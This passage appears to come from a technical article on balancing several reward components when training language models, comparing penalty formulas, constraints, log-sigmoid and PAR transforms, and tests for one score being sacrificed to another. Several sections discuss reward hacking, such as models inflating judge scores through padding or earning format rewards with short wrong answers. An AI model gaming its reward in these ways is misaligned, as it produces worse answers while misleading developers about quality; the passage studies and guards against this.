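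The slope is negative when the average shortfall exceeds $1/(2\beta)$. In the earlier example, one response in sixteen passes a criterion and has normalized scores of zero on the other four. Its average shortfall is 0.62, so at β = 1 its reward would rise if its top score fell slightly. Passing still earns more than failing at β = 1, but at β = 2 it earns less (−0.19 versus −0.07).

Measuring the shortfall from a fixed target $t_j$ removes the problem:

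$$R = \bar x - \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max(t_j - x_j,\,0)^2 \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{M}\Big[1 + 2\lambda\max(t_j - x_j,\,0)\Big]$$

The target doesn't move when another score changes, so the slope is never below $1/M$, whatever the value of λ. A strong component therefore keeps all the influence it has in a plain average, whereas under SoftMin its influence shrinks as the gap widens. The formula also limits how much of a strong score is worth giving up to raise a weak one. If λ is 2 and a weak score is 0.5 below its target, one point on the weak component is worth at most three points on a component that has reached its target.

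The drawback is that someone has to choose a target for every component, using raw scores on comparable scales. This exact formula appears to be untested in language model training, though developers have tested several closely related ones.

### Floors and constraints

A hard floor sets the whole reward to zero if a component falls below a minimum. No other score can then make up for the failure, but all failing responses get the same reward, so the model can't learn which came closer to the minimum.

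Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* when they trained a small vision-language model to plan a car's path. The benchmark's overall score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, or breaks a rule on direction or traffic lights. Otherwise it is a weighted average of qualities such as progress and comfort. Training directly on this score made the model worse than it was at the start.

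Their alternative treats each rule as a constraint on how often the model may break it. If $J_R$ is the expected main reward, $J_{C_k}$ the rate at which the model breaks rule $k$, and $d_k$ the permitted rate, training solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda_k$ is a weight that training raises while the model breaks the rule too often and lowers once the model complies. The table shows results on real driving scenes, with a permitted violation rate of 1% for each constrained rule.

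| Training reward | Stayed in drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Overall score with hard floors | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Fixed equal weights | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Constraints with adjusted weights | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

The constraints worked best, but the model still left the drivable area in 7.2% of scenes, well above the 1% limit. Progress also fell slightly, so the improvement involved a trade-off.

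In a mathematics experiment, Girgis and colleagues made short answers the main goal and treated correctness as a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 76.8% under GDPO, but its answers were twice as long (257 tokens against 127). At 1.5 billion parameters, correctness rose from 62.9% to 71.2% with no increase in length.

A constraint protects a strong score only down to its threshold. In a simple grid game where the agent had to avoid lava and keep its battery charged, the rates of both failures rose towards the permitted 1%, because the agent had nothing to gain from doing better. To prevent levelling down, a developer could set the threshold for each strong component at the starting model's own score, although this would also lock in any score that was already inflated.

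The main difficulty with this approach is choosing the thresholds. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), a looser limit on harm produced a more helpful but less harmless model. Wang and colleagues point out that one earlier constrained method needed ground-truth judgements to find its thresholds.

Constraints of this kind also apply to averages over many responses. At each step the model trains on a weighted sum of scores, so a good score can still offset a failure within the same response.

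Constraints did less well in an independent comparison. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. When they used a constraint method of the same family, accuracy still fell at least 10 points from its peak on both Qwen2.5 models they compared.

### The log-sigmoid transform and its successor

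The transformed reward that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, $\log\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, works like a smooth fixed-target penalty, with the reference score as the target. Its slope is $1-\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, the probability that people would prefer the reference response. The slope is therefore 0.9 when people prefer the reference 90% of the time and 0.01 when they prefer it 1% of the time. Because the slope is never negative, the sum of the transformed rewards is monotone.

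The logarithm follows from the goal of training. Suppose a developer wants each response's new probability to be proportional to $\pi_0\,p^{1/\gamma}$, where $\pi_0$ is its original probability and $p$ is the probability that it is good. Training on a reward $u$ with a KL penalty of strength $\gamma$ ideally produces probabilities proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{u/\gamma}$. The two match if $u = \log p$. With several qualities, $p$ is the probability that the response is good in every respect, which leads to the sum of transformed rewards described earlier.

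That sum assumes that the judgements of a given response are independent, so knowing the verdict on one quality doesn't help predict the verdict on another. A rubric with near-duplicate criteria breaks this assumption. If two criteria measure the same thing and a response has a 0.9 chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting both is 0.9, but the formula uses 0.81.

The references also replace weights. Lowering a quality's reference makes its reward level off sooner, so training shifts towards the other qualities. In their RLHF experiments with both rewards, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the starting model's 75th percentile instead of the median, to give helpfulness more influence.

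Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed a direct successor to the transform in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), drops the logarithm and uses $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$ itself, which always lies between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with each method and had a judge compare each trained model with the starting model, correcting for length. A score of 50% would mean no improvement.

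| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid version prevented most of the damage but didn't improve on the starting model. The experiment used PPO, and Fu and colleagues think PAR helps largely by stabilizing PPO's critic network. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic and is the basis of most of the multi-reward experiments described earlier.

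PAR also shapes a single reward, and adding several PAR scores would again let a high score on one quality offset a low score on another. Suppose one response has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 of being good on two qualities, and another has 0.45 on both. The sums are 1.0 and 0.9, so the uneven response ranks higher, although its chance of being good on both is only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the even one. Multiplying the PAR scores would restore the log-sigmoid ranking and keep the reward between 0 and 1, but Fu and colleagues didn't test that combination.

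*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a method for arranging lists of recommended items, uses a similar product. It rescales each score within the group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, raises any result below a small positive floor to that floor, and takes a weighted geometric mean. The floor prevents one low score from reducing the whole reward to zero. But the lowest score in a group gets the floor value even if it is only slightly worse than the rest. With a floor of 0.01 and two equal weights, a list with the group's highest score on one objective and its lowest on the other gets a reward of 0.10, while a list halfway between the lowest and highest scores on each objective gets 0.50. According to the paper, the formula doesn't guarantee improvement on every objective.

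### Apply priority weights after normalizing

Weights can protect an important component, but only if normalization doesn't cancel them. A weight applied to a component before its own normalization cancels out. If a developer instead normalizes the weighted sum of the raw scores, as GRPO does, the weights still have an effect, but it is distorted. Girgis and colleagues show that a component with weight $\lambda_k$ gets an effective weight of $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_k$ is the component's standard deviation in the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the total. In the earlier tool-calling example, the standard deviations were 2.24 for correctness and 0.5 for format, so equal weights gave correctness about 4.5 times as much influence as format. A larger weight on format could correct this in one group, but the next group would have different standard deviations.

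The driving experiments show how much it matters whether scores are normalized before or after they are added. The starting model's main weakness was leaving the drivable area, so the researchers also tried giving that component a weight of 0.8. Compared with equal weights, this raised the overall score only from 0.445 to 0.463 when they added the raw scores first, but from 0.490 to 0.623 when they normalized first. Even 0.623 was below the starting model's 0.651.

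With SoftMin, it also matters where the weight goes in the formula. In single runs by Montero and colleagues, weighting after normalization helped the plain average but not SoftMin. They multiplied each normalized score by its weight inside the exponential, which changes the effective k for that component. Take an essential criterion with a weight of 1 and an optional one with a weight of 0.3, at k = 2. If both have a normalized score of −1, the essential criterion has 13.5 times as much influence on the reward. If both have a score of 1, the optional criterion has slightly more influence than the essential one. Putting the weights outside the exponential avoids this reversal:

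$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-k z_j}}{\sum_j w_j}\right)$$

The essential criterion then has 3.3 times the influence of the optional one when their scores are equal. This version is monotone for any positive weights, but Montero and colleagues didn't report results for it.

### Before training: lower one score and recompute the reward

A developer can test a reward formula without training a model. For each logged response, the developer lowers one strong component score, leaves the others unchanged and recomputes the reward. If the reward rises, the formula rewards strict levelling down.

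The table shows the results of this test for an invented response with five components. Its reward is 0.416 with a variance penalty at β = 2, 0.448 with SoftMin at k = 4, and 0.468 with the fixed-target penalty at λ = 2. The last three columns show how much each reward changes when the score in that row falls by 0.1 and the other four stay the same.

| Component | Score | Target | Variance penalty | SoftMin | Fixed target |
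|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.039 | −0.028 | −0.056 |
| Completeness | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.055 | −0.059 | −0.056 |
| Clarity | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.031 | −0.019 | −0.032 |
| Format | 0.9 | 0.8 | **+0.001** | −0.004 | −0.020 |
| Safety | 1.0 | 1.0 | **+0.009** | −0.003 | −0.024 |

The variance penalty fails on format and safety. It would pass on format if the test used only a larger cut, such as 0.2, because that cut lowers the reward by 0.005. The test should therefore use cuts of several sizes, including small ones.

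SoftMin passes, but the size of the change matters as well as its sign. Under a plain average, each cut would reduce the reward by 0.020. SoftMin reduces it by only 0.003 when safety is cut, which would do little to discourage less safe answers if they were even slightly better in some other way.

When the formula uses normalized scores, the edited response should go into the same group as the original so that both are normalized with the same means and standard deviations. The test is whether the edited response ever gets the higher reward. Logs may also contain unedited pairs of responses to the same prompt in which one scores at least as high as the other on every component and higher on at least one. The reward should never rank the worse response higher. Both checks use scores the developer already has, so they need no further calls to a judge.

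To test the judge as well as the formula, a developer has to change the text of the answers, not just the scores. The closest published precedent is the editing experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Besides the medical edits described earlier, the researchers edited answers to 300 prompts in each of four domains and compared the results with how appropriateness changed after training on a weighted sum. They measured appropriateness with four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition.

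| Domain | Reward for naming an item without analysis | Reward for adding unrequested material | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

The naming edit correctly identified medicine as the domain at greatest risk. It did not identify the risk in science, where appropriateness fell because the model added correct but unrequested material. In writing, the reward for added material was almost as large as in medicine, yet appropriateness improved, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Such edits can show which changes raise a reward, but they don't reliably predict what a model will learn.

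### During training: compare every component with a control run

The most useful control is a second model trained on the plain average of the same components, with the same prompts and number of steps. If safety falls by the same amount in both runs, the balancing formula probably isn't responsible. The developer should compare raw scores, because normalized scores average zero in every run. If the gap between two components narrows, the developer should also report how much of the narrowing came from a drop in the stronger score, as in the earlier analysis of mathematics training.

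Lu and Jiang used a different kind of control, training a model on accuracy alone to test whether combining the components lowered accuracy. In that run, accuracy ended at 53.5%, 5.9 points below its peak. In the run that also trained on conciseness and clarity, it ended at 35.9%, 14.1 points below its peak. Some of the decline would therefore have happened without the other two components.

They also count a decline only when a component falls from its peak by more than a noise threshold and by more than 15% of its range, while another component improves. By this rule, 19 of 30 training runs on one mathematics dataset had a problem, and accuracy was what declined every time. The rule catches cases where one component gains as another falls, but it would miss strict levelling down because it requires another component to improve.

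To find strict levelling down, the developer checks for each prompt whether the strong score is lower than in the control run and no weak score is higher. Chance alone will produce many such cases. If two equally good models are compared on two components, and the scores vary independently without ties, the strong score will be lower on half the prompts and the weak score will also be lower on half of those, so 25% of prompts will look like levelling down. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces the noise, and a second control run with a different random seed shows how often the pattern appears by chance.

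The covariance between a component and the combined reward can give an earlier warning. If the responses with high rewards tend to be less safe, training will lower average safety. Lu and Jiang prove that for a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in component $m$ is approximately

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r_m] \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\big[\text{Cov}(r_m, s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the combined reward and the covariance is taken across responses to the same prompt. In the example of one pass in sixteen, the variance penalty at β = 1 gives a covariance of about −0.09 between passing the criterion and the reward, so training would make passing rarer. A negative covariance can also appear with a monotone formula when two qualities conflict, so it can be a sign of an exchange too.

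The warning takes little compute but is unreliable. In an instruction-following experiment, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and fell by 0.04. But in mathematics, accuracy fell from 50% to 36% although almost no prompts had a negative covariance. The same happened in summarization, where coverage of the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054. The formula describes only the next step, so it can fail to predict a decline that develops over many steps.

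Lu and Jiang also built a controller, COVER, that raises a component's weight when its covariance falls below a target. At the highest target they tested in mathematics, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. COVER didn't prevent the collapse in summarization.

A developer also needs quality measures outside the reward, and should test them by editing answers too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a general criterion that asks whether an answer responds to the question, stays in scope and suits the user. On this criterion, the training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers before any edits, 82% after the researchers padded them with terms from the rubric, and only 57% after they deleted the key sentence. The criterion would be good at detecting padding but poor at detecting missing advice.

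### Was the lost score real?

A falling score is welcome if reward hacking had inflated it. To check, the developer can have people, or a judge from another model family, rescore responses from the control run and the new run for the quality the score measures. If the training judge's score fell but the independent score didn't, the lost points were probably inflated.

In the medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding the general criterion to ProRubric, the study's grouped reward, seemed to reduce rubric coverage by 1.8 points, according to a judge from the same family as the training judge. The decline appeared in all three training runs. There was no consistent change when DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge from another family, scored the same responses. The related judge seemed to give longer answers higher scores, and the new criterion had made the answers shorter.

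Growing disagreement between judges is another sign of inflation. Before training on the weighted sum, the related judge passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 27.5% of the doctors' criteria. After training, this happened on 44% to 46% of them. Outside judges can also be wrong, and two of them disagreed sharply about the science answers, so human ratings are worth the expense when the lost score concerns safety or accuracy.

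Sometimes a model gets a high score on one component with answers that fail at the task, even though the score itself is accurate. When Yuan and colleagues trained a mathematics model with equal weights, much of its high format score came from short, wrong answers. Their adaptive method, AMRP, lowered the format score but raised accuracy. Rescoring the format would not reveal the problem, because a program had checked it correctly both times. The useful measure is the share of answers that are both correct and well formatted.

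Yuan and colleagues don't report the share of answers that were both correct and well formatted, but their averages limit it. With equal weights, the share is at most 37.5%, because only 37.5% of answers were correct. With the adaptive method, 86.6% of answers on the easiest test set were correct and 93.2% were well formatted, so at least 79.8% met both requirements. The same calculation gives at least 38.3% on the middle set and no useful minimum on the hardest, for an average of at least 39%. The adaptive method therefore produced more answers that met both requirements than equal weights did, even though the format score fell by 24 points.

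The table gives the likely explanation when a strong component's score falls relative to the control run.

| Independent measure of that quality | Weaker components | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Holds steady or improves | Any result | The earlier score was inflated |
| Falls | At least one improves | Exchange |
| Falls | None improves | Strict levelling down |

In the last case, the score-lowering test can help find the cause. If the reward rises when the developer lowers that score in the logged responses, the formula is the cause and needs a smaller penalty or a fixed target. If the reward falls, the formula didn't directly reward the drop, which more likely came from a side effect of training or from chance.
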